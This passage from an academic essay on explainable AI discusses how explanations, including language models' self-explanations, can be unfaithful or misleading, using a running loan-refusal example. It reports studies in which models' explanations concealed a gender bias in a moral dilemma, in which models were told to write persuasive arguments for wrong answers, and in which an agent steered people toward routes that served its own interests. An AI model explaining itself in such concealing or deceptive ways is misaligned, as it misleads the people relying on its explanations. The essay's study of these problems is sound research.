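Another objection, from Mayne and colleagues, is that hint tests will stop working as models improve. If a model ignores the hint, it has no influence to acknowledge, so the test reveals nothing about its explanations. They quote Anthropic's statement in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. This was not yet a problem for the models Young tested, since hints still changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the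 model.

### Evidence that self-explanations carry information

Mayne and colleagues test faithfulness by measuring how much a self-explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers. Their main result, given in the section on comprehensibility, was that explanations from all 18 models improved predictions. The test has the advantage of working on ordinary cases, without a trick in the prompt.

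The result also bears on whether models have access to the process that produces their answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that they do not, so their explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. Against this, Mayne and colleagues point out that a model's own explanations help readers more than explanations from models of other families, closing 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the gap to perfect prediction, depending on the family. The advantage held even for the Gemma 3 models, which do not write a chain of thought first and so could not simply have been summarising one.

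The advantage is small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues see it as evidence of introspection. It might also arise without introspection, because the same tendencies shape both a model's answers and its explanations. Which account is right doesn't matter to a reader who only wants an accurate description of the model's behaviour.

How much the explanations helped depended on the subject. They closed 42.8 per cent of the gap for predictions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, so that swerving would kill the men, it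 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

That case suggests that the explanation concealed a bias, but Mayne and colleagues found little sign of a general pattern. When models predicted people's income, their explanations were most misleading about education and occupation, while sex, race and age made no difference. The researchers think models mostly have difficulty describing how they use the features that matter for the task. Some of the shortfall also comes from inconsistent answers. A reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would close only 77.8 per cent of the gap, compared with 35.6 per cent for a reader with its explanations.

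These findings are compatible with the results on hints, because the tests concern different claims. Suppose a lender had a language model decide on loans, and the model explained a refusal by citing the applicant's low income. That explanation could help people predict most of the model's other decisions. It could also leave out a note from the branch manager that had changed the outcome in this case, and only a test that removed the note would reveal its influence.

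## How explanations mislead their readers

The lender's letter to Ana, "Your income is below the 3,000 euros we require", is faithful, since her income alone was enough for the model to refuse her. But it leaves her believing that another 200 euros a month would get her the loan. She has inferred that the model approves people who earn at least 3,000 euros, which doesn't follow from the fact that it refuses people who earn less. Because of her debt and short tenure, the model would still refuse her at that income.

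Most people would make the same inference because they expect speakers to follow Grice's maxim of quantity. A child who hears "no dessert unless you eat your vegetables" expects dessert after eating the vegetables, and can fairly complain if there isn't any.

### A definition based on the reader's beliefs

An explanation misleads a reader if it creates or strengthens a false belief about the system, even if every statement in it is true. To find out whether the letter misled Ana, one has to ask what she believes after reading it, compare that with how the model works, and estimate what she would have believed without it. Even if she already assumed that lenders look only at income, the letter misled her if it made her more certain.

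An explanation can inform and mislead the same person. In the prediction test described in the section on comprehensibility, the income letter improved its reader's overall score but caused one new mistake, and Ana acts on that mistaken belief.

An explanation can be false without misleading anyone. Suppose the lender's leaflet shows income, debt and tenure as weights on a pair of scales, although the model only checks whether an applicant passes certain tests. If the leaflet prints the tests beside the picture, readers will still know what to expect. Without them, readers could wrongly conclude that a very high income makes up for a large debt. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely use such deliberate distortions, called idealisations, and rejects the view that explanations of AI are worthless because they are not strictly true. But Sullivan also finds that the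 leading feature attribution methods and counterfactual explanations fall short as idealisations.

Sometimes a reader is misled through carelessness. Suppose the lender sends out the full rule, clearly worded, and one applicant reads only the first line and concludes that income is all that counts. The letter misled him by the definition, but the fault seems to be his. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) separates such user-specific failures from system-specific ones. Resistance to misrepresentation allows for them, because it only requires that an explanation be unlikely to mislead its expected readers. But if a third of applicants stop after the first line, the lender can expect this and should put the condition on debt and tenure there.

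Finally, suppose the lender knows that its debt records are full of errors, and mentions only income so that applicants won't ask about debt. Ana comes to believe that her debt is no obstacle. She would have formed the same belief if a clerk had chosen the same sentence to save space, so the motive affects how much the lender is to blame but not whether the letter misled her. If Ana had already read the full rule in a newspaper, the letter would not have misled her, even though the lender intended it to.

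### What readers take an explanation to include

Ana made her mistake about the raise because she assumed the letter was complete. A counterfactual can cause the opposite mistake. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 3,000 euros and a debt of 10,000, she may think she has to pay off 2,000 euros of debt. If she can't, she may give up, even though with the higher income she could qualify by staying in her job for three more years instead.

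Readers may also assume that an explanation will still hold when they act on it. The income letter describes the model that refused Ana in March. If the lender raises the threshold to 3,200 euros in June, she could meet every condition she knows of and still be refused. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that unscrupulous providers can exploit readers' assumptions about the model's stability.

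Some of these beliefs are easy to prevent. The lender could add, "This was not the only condition you failed to meet, and our conditions may change." Ana still wouldn't know what the other conditions were, but she would know to ask before relying on a raise.

### Correlation in the model and cause in the world

Many models learn which features correlate with an outcome but not what causes it. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether counterfactual explanations lead people to confuse correlation with causation. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used nine facts about Tom to predict that he earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each fact, such as that the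 system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary. People who saw the counterfactuals recommended these changes significantly more strongly than either of the other groups. Learning about the AI's prediction without the counterfactuals did not significantly change the recommendations.

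People's ratings of what they expected changed when they learned about the prediction, but the counterfactuals had no significant further effect on these ratings. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed people's beliefs about what causes a high salary rather than their beliefs about which features predict one. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small change in beliefs about which features are predictive. In a second experiment, telling people that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes weakened the counterfactuals' effect on beliefs about causes but did not clearly remove it.

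The counterfactual about the office plant could describe the system accurately, but buying a plant would change only the prediction, not Tom's pay. For Ana, though, the model's output is the decision she cares about. If she meets the conditions, she gets the loan, even if they have nothing to do with repaying it. She would be misled only if she concluded, for example, that staying in a job for five years makes people better at paying their debts.

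### Reasons that the reader supplies

If a bank clerk circled the income on Ana's loan application, she would probably take it to mean that the clerk thought she couldn't afford the repayments. She might read a computer's highlight the same way, even though the model only compares her income with a threshold and doesn't assess what she can afford.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish causal attribution (an account of the steps that led to a decision) from social attribution (the intentions people read into those steps). They cite a 1944 experiment in which people described moving geometric shapes as having emotions and intentions. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation program always makes doctors male may conclude that it believes all doctors are men.

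The main case is a system in which a selector highlights some words in a text and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers have generally accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor has no other input. But the selector may already have computed an answer and chosen words that will make the predictor give it. This can mislead readers who assume that the selector picked out the important words before any decision was made, as a person summarising a report would.

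Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review by someone who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The system classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in the negative reviews it learned from. But its developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector therefore passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which classifies the review as negative. A reader sees an understandable mistake about one word and does not learn that replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the result.

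To look for such hidden signals in real systems, the researchers trained another model to predict a system's decision from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On a collection of film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the model was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. The highlights therefore carried information that a reader would not think to look for, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions. Reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places.

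The highlight in the review about Iran leaves out the word that determined the system's decision. Whether that makes it unfaithful depends on what one takes the highlight to claim, as Shanklin and colleagues argue of faithfulness in general. It is accurate if it means only that the predictor saw this word and no other, but most people would read it as the reason for the system's decision, which is inaccurate.

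Some designers give readers the kinds of reasons they expect. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake online reviews, then had a language model write explanations that used the same cues, such as how much detail a reviewer gives about using the product. In a test with 166 people, these explanations compared favourably with highlighted words on measures including understandability, trust and persuasiveness. But if the system that detects fake reviews doesn't use those cues, such an explanation confirms the reader's mistaken idea of how the system works. Naveed and colleagues describe highlighted words as reflecting correlations the model has learned rather than cues people find meaningful. Readers may find the highlights unsatisfying partly because the model's reasons are unlike theirs.

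### Choosing among true explanations

The section on relevance found two minimal sufficient reasons for Ana's refusal, so the lender could truthfully send her either of two letters:

- "We refused your application because your income is below 3,000 euros."
- "We refused your application because you owe more than 10,000 euros and have been in your job for less than five years."

The lender chooses which false belief Ana forms when it chooses which letter to send. The second letter would mislead her as much as the first, because she would pay off some debt and then be refused again over her income.

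This model has only four features, one of which it ignores. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, note that real systems typically describe a person with dozens or hundreds of features. They argue that this gives a provider many possible explanations to choose from, and that outsiders would not notice if the provider chose the one that suited it. Providers can also manipulate the explanation methods.

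Martens and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer whose self-driving car has had an accident. In its published explanations, the company mentions poor road conditions and human error but leaves out the car's delayed braking. Each statement may be correct, so checking them one by one would not reveal the omission. An investigator would have to ask what else contributed to the accident.

A lender can report selectively without intending to, for example by installing a program that prints only one counterfactual per loan refusal.

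### Pitfalls and deliberate deception

Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, use the term "pitfall" for unintended harm from an explanation, as opposed to dark patterns, which are meant to trick users. Their example comes from a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in plain language, one used plain language without reasons, and one displayed only numbers. The numbers were the program's estimates of how good each available move was, but nobody told the participants this or which number belonged to which move.

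People with and without a background in AI both put too much faith in the robot's numbers, but for different reasons. Those with a background associated mathematics with logical thinking. They rated the robot that gave numbers as the hardest to understand but also the most intelligent, and many thought they could use the numbers later even if they couldn't understand them now. Those without a background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and did not expect either reaction.

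A designer who has read this study could add meaningless numbers to a product to make it seem clever. Ehsan and Riedl point out that anyone can turn a pitfall into a dark pattern by creating it on purpose. A provider that discovers a pitfall and does nothing falls between an accidental pitfall and a deliberate dark pattern. Suppose the lender learns from complaints that hundreds of people reapply after a small raise and are refused again. If it keeps sending the same letter, it can no longer call the result an accident, even if it never set out to deceive anyone. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) likewise traces deceptive explanations to organisations' priorities, technical limitations and human biases as well as to malice.

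The remedy depends on whether a provider misleads its readers by accident or on purpose. A provider that has fallen into a pitfall by accident would want to know, so it has a reason to test its explanations on readers and fix them. Ehsan and Riedl recommend designs that make people stop and think, for instance by asking them what the system would do if something were different. A provider that means to deceive has no reason to test its explanations honestly or to publish the results.

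### Experiments with deceptive explanations

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. Roughly half the participants saw only the verdict. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers generated by having the language model GPT-3 complete a sentence beginning "This is true because" or "This is false because". They called an explanation deceptive if it presented a false headline as true or a true one as false.

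| Effect on belief (points on the five-point scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| further effect of adding a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong verdict caused most of the damage, but the explanations added nearly half as much again. People also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that falsehoods are more persuasive, because someone who already thinks a headline is probably true can raise their rating only a little when an honest explanation supports it, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it.

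People believed false headlines less when the reasons in a deceptive explanation did not support its conclusion (0.35 points lower, p = 0.02). The corresponding difference for true headlines was not significant. Danry and colleagues argue from this that people should be taught to spot bad arguments. This training would not protect them against a valid argument from false premises, which they could catch only by knowing or checking the facts.

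An earlier paper from the same project, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest overconfidence as the reason, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. The paper also repeats the experiment with trivia, and its sample material wrongly classes the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange, which is correct, as deceptive. The headline results don't depend on the trivia, but the mistake shows how hard it is to prepare such material correctly.

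These explanations were arguments about the news, not descriptions of how the AI had reached its verdict, so the experiment measured false beliefs about the world rather than about the system. It supports the narrower point that giving reasons for an output makes people more likely to accept it, even when the reasons are bad. GPT-3 is also a very old model, and current ones would probably be more persuasive.

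In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of wrong answers to 500 multiple-choice questions that require common sense. For each question, they chose the second-best answer and told a language model to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct. People rated how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation.

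| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases are statistically significant, but only the one for GPT-4 is large enough to matter much. The "before" ratings should be about the same in every row, because people had not yet seen an explanation, but they differ by more than any of the explanations changed them. The raters evidently used the scale very differently, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

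Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo look for ten persuasive strategies in the explanations, and it found selective evidence in 67 to 79 per cent of those for the common-sense questions. In a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90 per cent of the explanations reframed the question. In one example, the premise is that two young boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the hypothesis is that two boys throw pebbles into a body of water. The hypothesis clearly follows, but GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, "neutral", on the grounds that the hypothesis left out the boys' clothes and the path. This replaces the question of whether the hypothesis follows with the question of whether it includes every detail of the premise, and a reader who doesn't notice the switch may find the argument reasonable.

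Ajwani and colleagues call this effect a pitfall because a person might unknowingly ask a model to explain a wrong answer. In their experiment, though, they instructed the model to convince people and, for the common-sense questions, not to admit that other answers were possible. The results show what models can do on request, but they don't show how often models do it unprompted. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found models' explanations of their own wrong answers persuasive.

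An explainer can also influence people without saying anything false. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and asked them to choose one. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, that served the agent's interests, as if a shopkeeper had paid for drivers to pass the shop. People could change their choice after seeing the recommendation.

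| How the agent supported its recommendation | Share of choices changed |
|---|---|
| long, truthful remarks about distance, terrain and traffic signals in general | over 43% |
| a comparison with slower routes only | over 43% |
| flattering remarks about the driver's good taste | 18% |
| general formulas for travel time | 15% |
| no explanation, only a table of routes ranked by speed | 10.7% |

The comparison with slower routes, like the income letter, is true but leaves out the alternative that matters. The long remarks show that adding more true statements does not fix this if none of them is relevant to the choice. Masters and colleagues measured people's choices but not their beliefs, so some people may have switched out of curiosity or politeness. The agent with the table also differed from the others in more than one way, and the table itself may have helped people see that the recommendation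 was bad.

### Which readers and which providers to plan for

Whether an explanation is likely to mislead depends on which reader it is judged by. One could choose the average reader, because somebody will misunderstand any text, and warning against every rare misreading would make it longer for everyone. But the harm is rarely spread evenly, which is a reason to choose the most vulnerable reader instead. For example, a loan applicant who has signed a contract for a car because she expects to be approved loses much more from a false belief than one who just has to apply again.

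An average can also hide the problem. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants get the income letter and all conclude that 3,000 euros a month will be enough. If 900 of them already meet the condition on debt or tenure, their conclusion is true, and the letter misleads only 10 per cent of its readers, but that includes every applicant in Ana's position. These applicants are vulnerable because they failed more than one test, not because they are less intelligent or careful than the others. The lender knows who they are.

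In other cases, it is hard to predict who is vulnerable. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that technical terms may convince a layperson of a diagnosis that a doctor would recognize as flawed. But a background in AI did not protect people from the robot's numbers, and Danry and colleagues found that a high score on a test of reflective thinking gave no significant protection. A provider therefore can't assume that experts are safe. The best approach is probably to check each foreseeable group of readers separately, including groups defined by their situation, and to accept an explanation only if it misleads few people in each group.

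The other choice is whether to assume that the provider is honest. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, where the provider and the reader want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin cancer detector wants doctors to use it well, and an engineer looking for a bug has no reason to deceive herself. In such cases the main danger is pitfalls, and judging explanation methods by what a dishonest provider could do with them would rule out useful tools.

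Bordt and colleagues give a refused loan as an example of an adversarial context. The bank knows that the applicant may use an explanation to contest the decision, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest. They conclude that explanations generated after the fact for single decisions are pointless or even harmful in such contexts. They argue that outsiders can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would do better to test the system's decisions directly. If society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, the only solution they see is to forbid black-box models and use ones people can inspect.

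That conclusion may be too strong for Ana's case, because her interests and the lender's only partly conflict. The lender earns money from loans, so it would benefit if she came back with a higher income and less debt. But it has little reason to tell her anything that would help her prove a mistake or discrimination, and she can't know from the letter which motive shaped it. A safer question is how much choice a form of explanation leaves to a self-interested provider. If the lender only has to give one true and sufficient reason, it can choose between two letters that would each mislead her, but if it has to give every minimal sufficient reason, it must mention her income, debt and tenure.

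## Why the criteria conflict, and which conflicts can be reduced

If the lender had to give every minimal sufficient reason for a refusal, it would have little room to mislead anyone. Ana's refusal has only two such reasons, but a model with hundreds of features could have thousands for a single decision, and no applicant would read them all. Making an explanation less misleading can therefore make it harder to understand, and the other criteria conflict in similar ways. Writing each conflict as an argument with numbered premises helps because a provider can reduce the conflict only if a premise is false or the provider can make it false.

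### Comprehensibility against faithfulness

1. An explanation that leaves out something the model depends on is wrong about at least one input.
2. Many models depend on more than a person can take in.
3. An explanation that is wrong about some inputs does not give its reader a real understanding of the model.

It follows that no explanation simple enough for people to follow can give them a real understanding of these models.

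Premise 1 can be proved for rules that omit a feature the model depends on. Here f(x) is the model's output on an input x, and g(x) is the output the rule predicts. The model depends on a feature if there are two inputs, a and b, that differ only in that feature and have f(a) ≠ f(b). A rule that omits the feature must predict the same output for both, so g(a) = g(b). If both predictions were correct, then f(a) = g(a) = g(b) = f(b), which contradicts f(a) ≠ f(b). The rule is therefore wrong about a or b.

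For example, suppose applicants a and b both have an income of 3,000 euros and two years in the job, but a owes 12,000 euros and b owes 10,000. The lender's model refuses a and approves b, so any rule that leaves out debt gets one of them wrong.

Of the eight combinations of passing and failing the tests for income, debt and tenure, the model approves three.

| Rule | Combinations it gets right | Whom it gets wrong |
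|---|---|---|
| always refuse | 5 | everyone the model approves |
| approve if income is high enough | 7 | people with enough income, high debt and short tenure |
| approve if income is high enough and debt is low | 7 | people with enough income, high debt and long tenure |
| the full rule | 8 | nobody |

Adding debt to the income rule changes which applicants it gets wrong but doesn't make it more accurate. The income rule is wrong about Ana after a raise, and the rule with income and debt is wrong about Ben, whom the model approves despite his debt. A rule that used only debt and tenure could be no more accurate than one that refused everybody. The count gives equal weight to all eight combinations. If hardly anyone with enough income had both high debt and short tenure, the income rule would be right about nearly every real applicant.

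Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a more general version, which also covers rules that mention every feature but simplify how the features combine. Let K(f) be the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs as f. This quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The theorem is that

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

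where c is a constant that depends only on the kind of computer. The proof again works by contradiction. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

The theorem concerns what a model does, not how big it is, so a huge network that in effect applies one simple test can have a short and perfect explanation. A shorter program is also not necessarily easier to read. Participants in Lage and colleagues' study were slower when rules saved space by defining new terms.

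Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. This is too strong, because the theorem guarantees only one mistake. Suppose a simple rule wrongly predicts the decision for one applicant in ten million. Its worst error is as large as possible, since a yes-or-no prediction can only be right or wrong, but its average error is negligible.

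A newer result concerns systems that produce text or images. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if one can calculate from it the probability of every possible output. They prove that, for each input x and output y,

−log Q(y|x) + L + 2 log(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives output y, L is the length of the explanation once encoded for a computer, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Suppose the right output is a long and intricate text, so that C(y|x) is large. A good system gives that text a fairly high probability, which makes the first term small, so the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang infer that developers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will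 never be completely faithful.

The inequality puts practically no limit on explanations of the refusal of Ana's application. The model's output is one of two words, which a tiny program can print, so C(y|x) is tiny too. By their definition, "the model is certain to refuse this application" is a completely faithful explanation, although it gives her no reason. They leave partly faithful explanations, the kind most people receive, to future work.

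One objection to premise 1 is that a local explanation need not cover every input. "The model refuses everyone who earns less than 3,000 euros" leaves out debt and tenure but is true of every applicant, because it doesn't apply to people who earn more. Even when an explanation does make predictions, they are easier to get right if they only need to hold near one input. Rao proves that, for a given complexity, the worst error of the best explanation near one input is no larger than that of the best explanation over all inputs, because the best overall explanation can also be used locally. Sometimes a better local explanation exists.

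How much this helps depends on where the reader will apply the explanation. The proof about omitted features also holds within a small region if that region contains both a and b. Ana wants to know what would happen if she earned 3,000 euros and paid off some debt, so the region that interests her contains such a pair. A local explanation that does not cover that region is faithful, but she may still draw her own conclusions about the region.

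### Could the lender just use a simpler model?

According to Premise 2, models depend on more than people can take in. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies that important decisions need such models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she accepts that explanations of a black box must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and readers can't tell which ones. Rudin therefore wants high-stakes decisions to come from models that people can inspect directly.

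Rudin calls it a myth that choosing a simple model must mean losing much accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, yet it is no more accurate than three if-then rules based on age and the number of past crimes. A long questionnaire is also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the answers at random, about 73 per cent of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

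In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains why simple models often do well. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that two people with the same recorded features can end up differently. Noise limits how accurate any model can be, so many different models perform about equally well. Among so many good models, some are likely to be simple. For example, when Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, complicated methods did no better than a basic statistical model. Engineers who could read the basic model helped the team correct its data, which improved the predictions.

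The argument does not extend to every kind of AI. Rudin grants that extremely complicated networks dominate image recognition and language, where the input usually determines the right answer. For example, whether a photograph contains a chair does not depend on chance. Loan repayment is much closer to the noisy case, since two identical applicants can have different luck.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is real when none of the accurate models is interpretable. This has to be checked case by case, and Rudin would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule that would prohibit using a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless its user proves that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

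The evidence since then is mixed. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The black box correctly ranked random pairs of cases, one from each class, 91.7 per cent of the time, and the interpretable model 90.0 per cent. Predictors built from explanations of the black box lost little of its accuracy, which somewhat favours keeping the black box and explaining it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier research on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which interpretable models were less accurate than opaque ones, but by a limited amount. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off, but also no inherent advantage in explainability for the interpretable models.

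Interpretable models also take more work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that an interpretable model usually matches a black box only after specialists have built a lot of subject knowledge into it. A bank can probably afford that for its main lending model, but a small charity sorting applications might not be able to.

For decisions like Ana's, Rudin's proposal looks like a good way to reduce the conflict between comprehensibility and faithfulness, with little and sometimes no loss of accuracy. It doesn't address the other ways an explanation can fail. For example, the letter from Ana's lender misled her even though the lender's model already fits on one line.

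### Can a false explanation give understanding?

According to Premise 3, an explanation that is wrong about some inputs cannot give real understanding. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) calls this line of thought the rationalization objection. LIME, for example, is an explanation method that makes small changes to an input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to those responses. Fleisher accepts that such a method computes something different from the original model and sometimes makes different predictions. The objection is that the resulting explanation is therefore a mere rationalisation, but Fleisher replies that the same reasoning would rule out much of science.

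Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law falsely assumes that molecules never interact. Students who learn it still understand something about gases, and the false assumption even helps, because it signals that the interactions hardly matter under ordinary conditions. He calls this flagging, and thinks LIME can do the same when it greys out the parts of an image that made no important difference. In one well-known case, LIME's explanation was simplified but good enough to show that a classifier which seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

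The analogy has a weak point. A physicist knows that molecules interact and so recognises the assumption as a deliberate simplification. Nobody has told Ana that the income rule leaves out her debt, so she can't recognise the rule as a simplification.

Sullivan's test for a good idealisation is that it distorts only what makes no difference. In 2021, a Dutch health institute assumed in its model of nitrogen pollution that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This made the calculation easier but put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. By Sullivan's test, leaving debt out of the explanation is harmless for an applicant with low debt but not for Ana, because debt will decide her next application.

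Rudin describes an explanation that could fail the test even though it predicts well. The news organisation ProPublica imitated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS never does. In that case, the explanation would wrongly identify race as a difference-maker in COMPAS.

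*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes the middle position that post-hoc explanations can give people a weak grasp of a model as a whole, but not an understanding of why it produces its outputs. On stricter views, that understanding requires knowing how the model actually produces them. A weak grasp may be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow.

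Premise 3 is therefore too strong. An explanation can be wrong about some inputs and still be useful if its errors don't affect what the reader wants to do and the reader knows roughly which inputs it gets wrong.

### Relevance against the avoidance of false beliefs

1. A relevant explanation selects a few causes and leaves out the rest.
2. Readers take whatever it leaves out to be unimportant.
3. Some of what it leaves out affects what they do next.

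A relevant explanation will therefore give some of its readers a false belief, as it did when Ana negotiated her raise.

In *We Can Measure XAI Explanations Better with Templates* (2020), Dodge and Burnett describe the two sides of this problem as soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that its claims about how the system works are true, and complete to the extent that it covers everything about how the system works. Soundness is close to faithfulness, and incompleteness misleads readers in premise 2.

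Dodge and Burnett illustrate a loss of completeness with a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and supports each prediction by counting similar people in its training data. The system labels one defendant likely to reoffend, but its explanation reports that only 20 of 80 similar people (25 per cent) did so, which undermines the prediction. A designer could avoid this by reporting only that the data contained 20 similar people who reoffended. That explanation would be shorter and still true, but a judge who read it would not learn about the 60 similar people who did not reoffend.

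Dodge and Burnett invented the second version as an example of bad design. They expect most people to agree that it is worse, but they know of no way to measure how much worse.

One response is to tell readers everything, giving up the selection that premise 1 says relevance requires, but people can take in only so much. Naveed and colleagues cite research by Liedeker and colleagues that found a "sweet spot" between explanations so detailed that they overwhelm people and ones so simple that people may find them unhelpful or misleading. The sweet spot presumably varies with the reader and the task, so a provider can't look up the right level of detail.

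Premise 3 is a better one to challenge, because a provider can often check whether an omission will matter. Suppose the lender plans to tell an applicant only about her income. It can first run the model once more with her income changed to 3,000 euros. If the model now approves her, the short letter is safe for someone who wants to reapply. If the model still refuses her, as it would refuse Ana, the lender needs to mention something else in the letter.

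Subhash and colleagues describe the standard this check enforces. If a loan applicant acts on the features in an explanation, the output should change, so her list must contain no false positives, though it can omit some features that matter. A scientist looking for new ideas in a model of how proteins interact has the opposite priority. She can use her own knowledge to discard a feature that turns out not to matter, but an important feature missing from the list might stay hidden for years. She will also accept a much longer list.

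### Relevance against comprehensibility

Ana first asks why the lender refused her, but her purpose is to get a loan. An answer that helps her do that is longer than one that only explains the refusal.

1. "Why was I refused?" has a correct answer that gives one minimal sufficient reason.
2. "What must I change?" has a correct answer only if it deals with every such reason.
3. A longer answer is harder to understand.

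The most useful answer for Ana's purpose is therefore harder to understand than the answer to the question she asked.

The second answer can grow quickly. As the section on relevance explained, Ana must change at least one feature from each minimal sufficient reason. If the reasons share no features, the number of ways to do this with the fewest changes is the product of the reasons' sizes. Her two reasons are {income} and {debt, tenure}, so she has 1 × 2 = 2 ways, each with two changes. Five separate reasons of three features each would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 ways, each with five changes, but the lender could still answer "why?" by listing the three features of any one reason.

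The second answer can also be the shorter one. If a more generous lender refused only people who failed all three tests, Ana's refusal would have a single reason with three features, and passing any one of the tests would get her the loan. "Raise your income to 3,000 euros" would be shorter than the explanation of the refusal and enough to act on. The conflict arises when a model has several independent grounds for the same decision, which is also when a single reason is most likely to mislead.

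Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, at least for short texts. In Lage and colleagues' experiment, extra lines slowed readers much less than new concepts did. Ana is more likely to be confused by how "and" and "or" combine than by an extra sentence, and better wording can fix that. But better wording can't fix a list of 243 alternatives. US guidance on refused credit says that listing more than four reasons is already unlikely to help.

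The usual solution is to pick one alternative, preferably one that the applicant can manage. This makes the answer short again, but it brings back the previous conflict because the lender is still selecting what to tell Ana, and she might give up if she can't manage that alternative. The lender can at least tell her that there are others and ask which of her circumstances she could change.

### Plausibility as a target

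The remaining conflict comes from how people choose explanations. Companies ask users to rate them, researchers compare designs by those ratings, and developers can train a language model to write whatever scores best.

1. Rewarding explanations for seeming reasonable favours the ones that fit what readers already believe.
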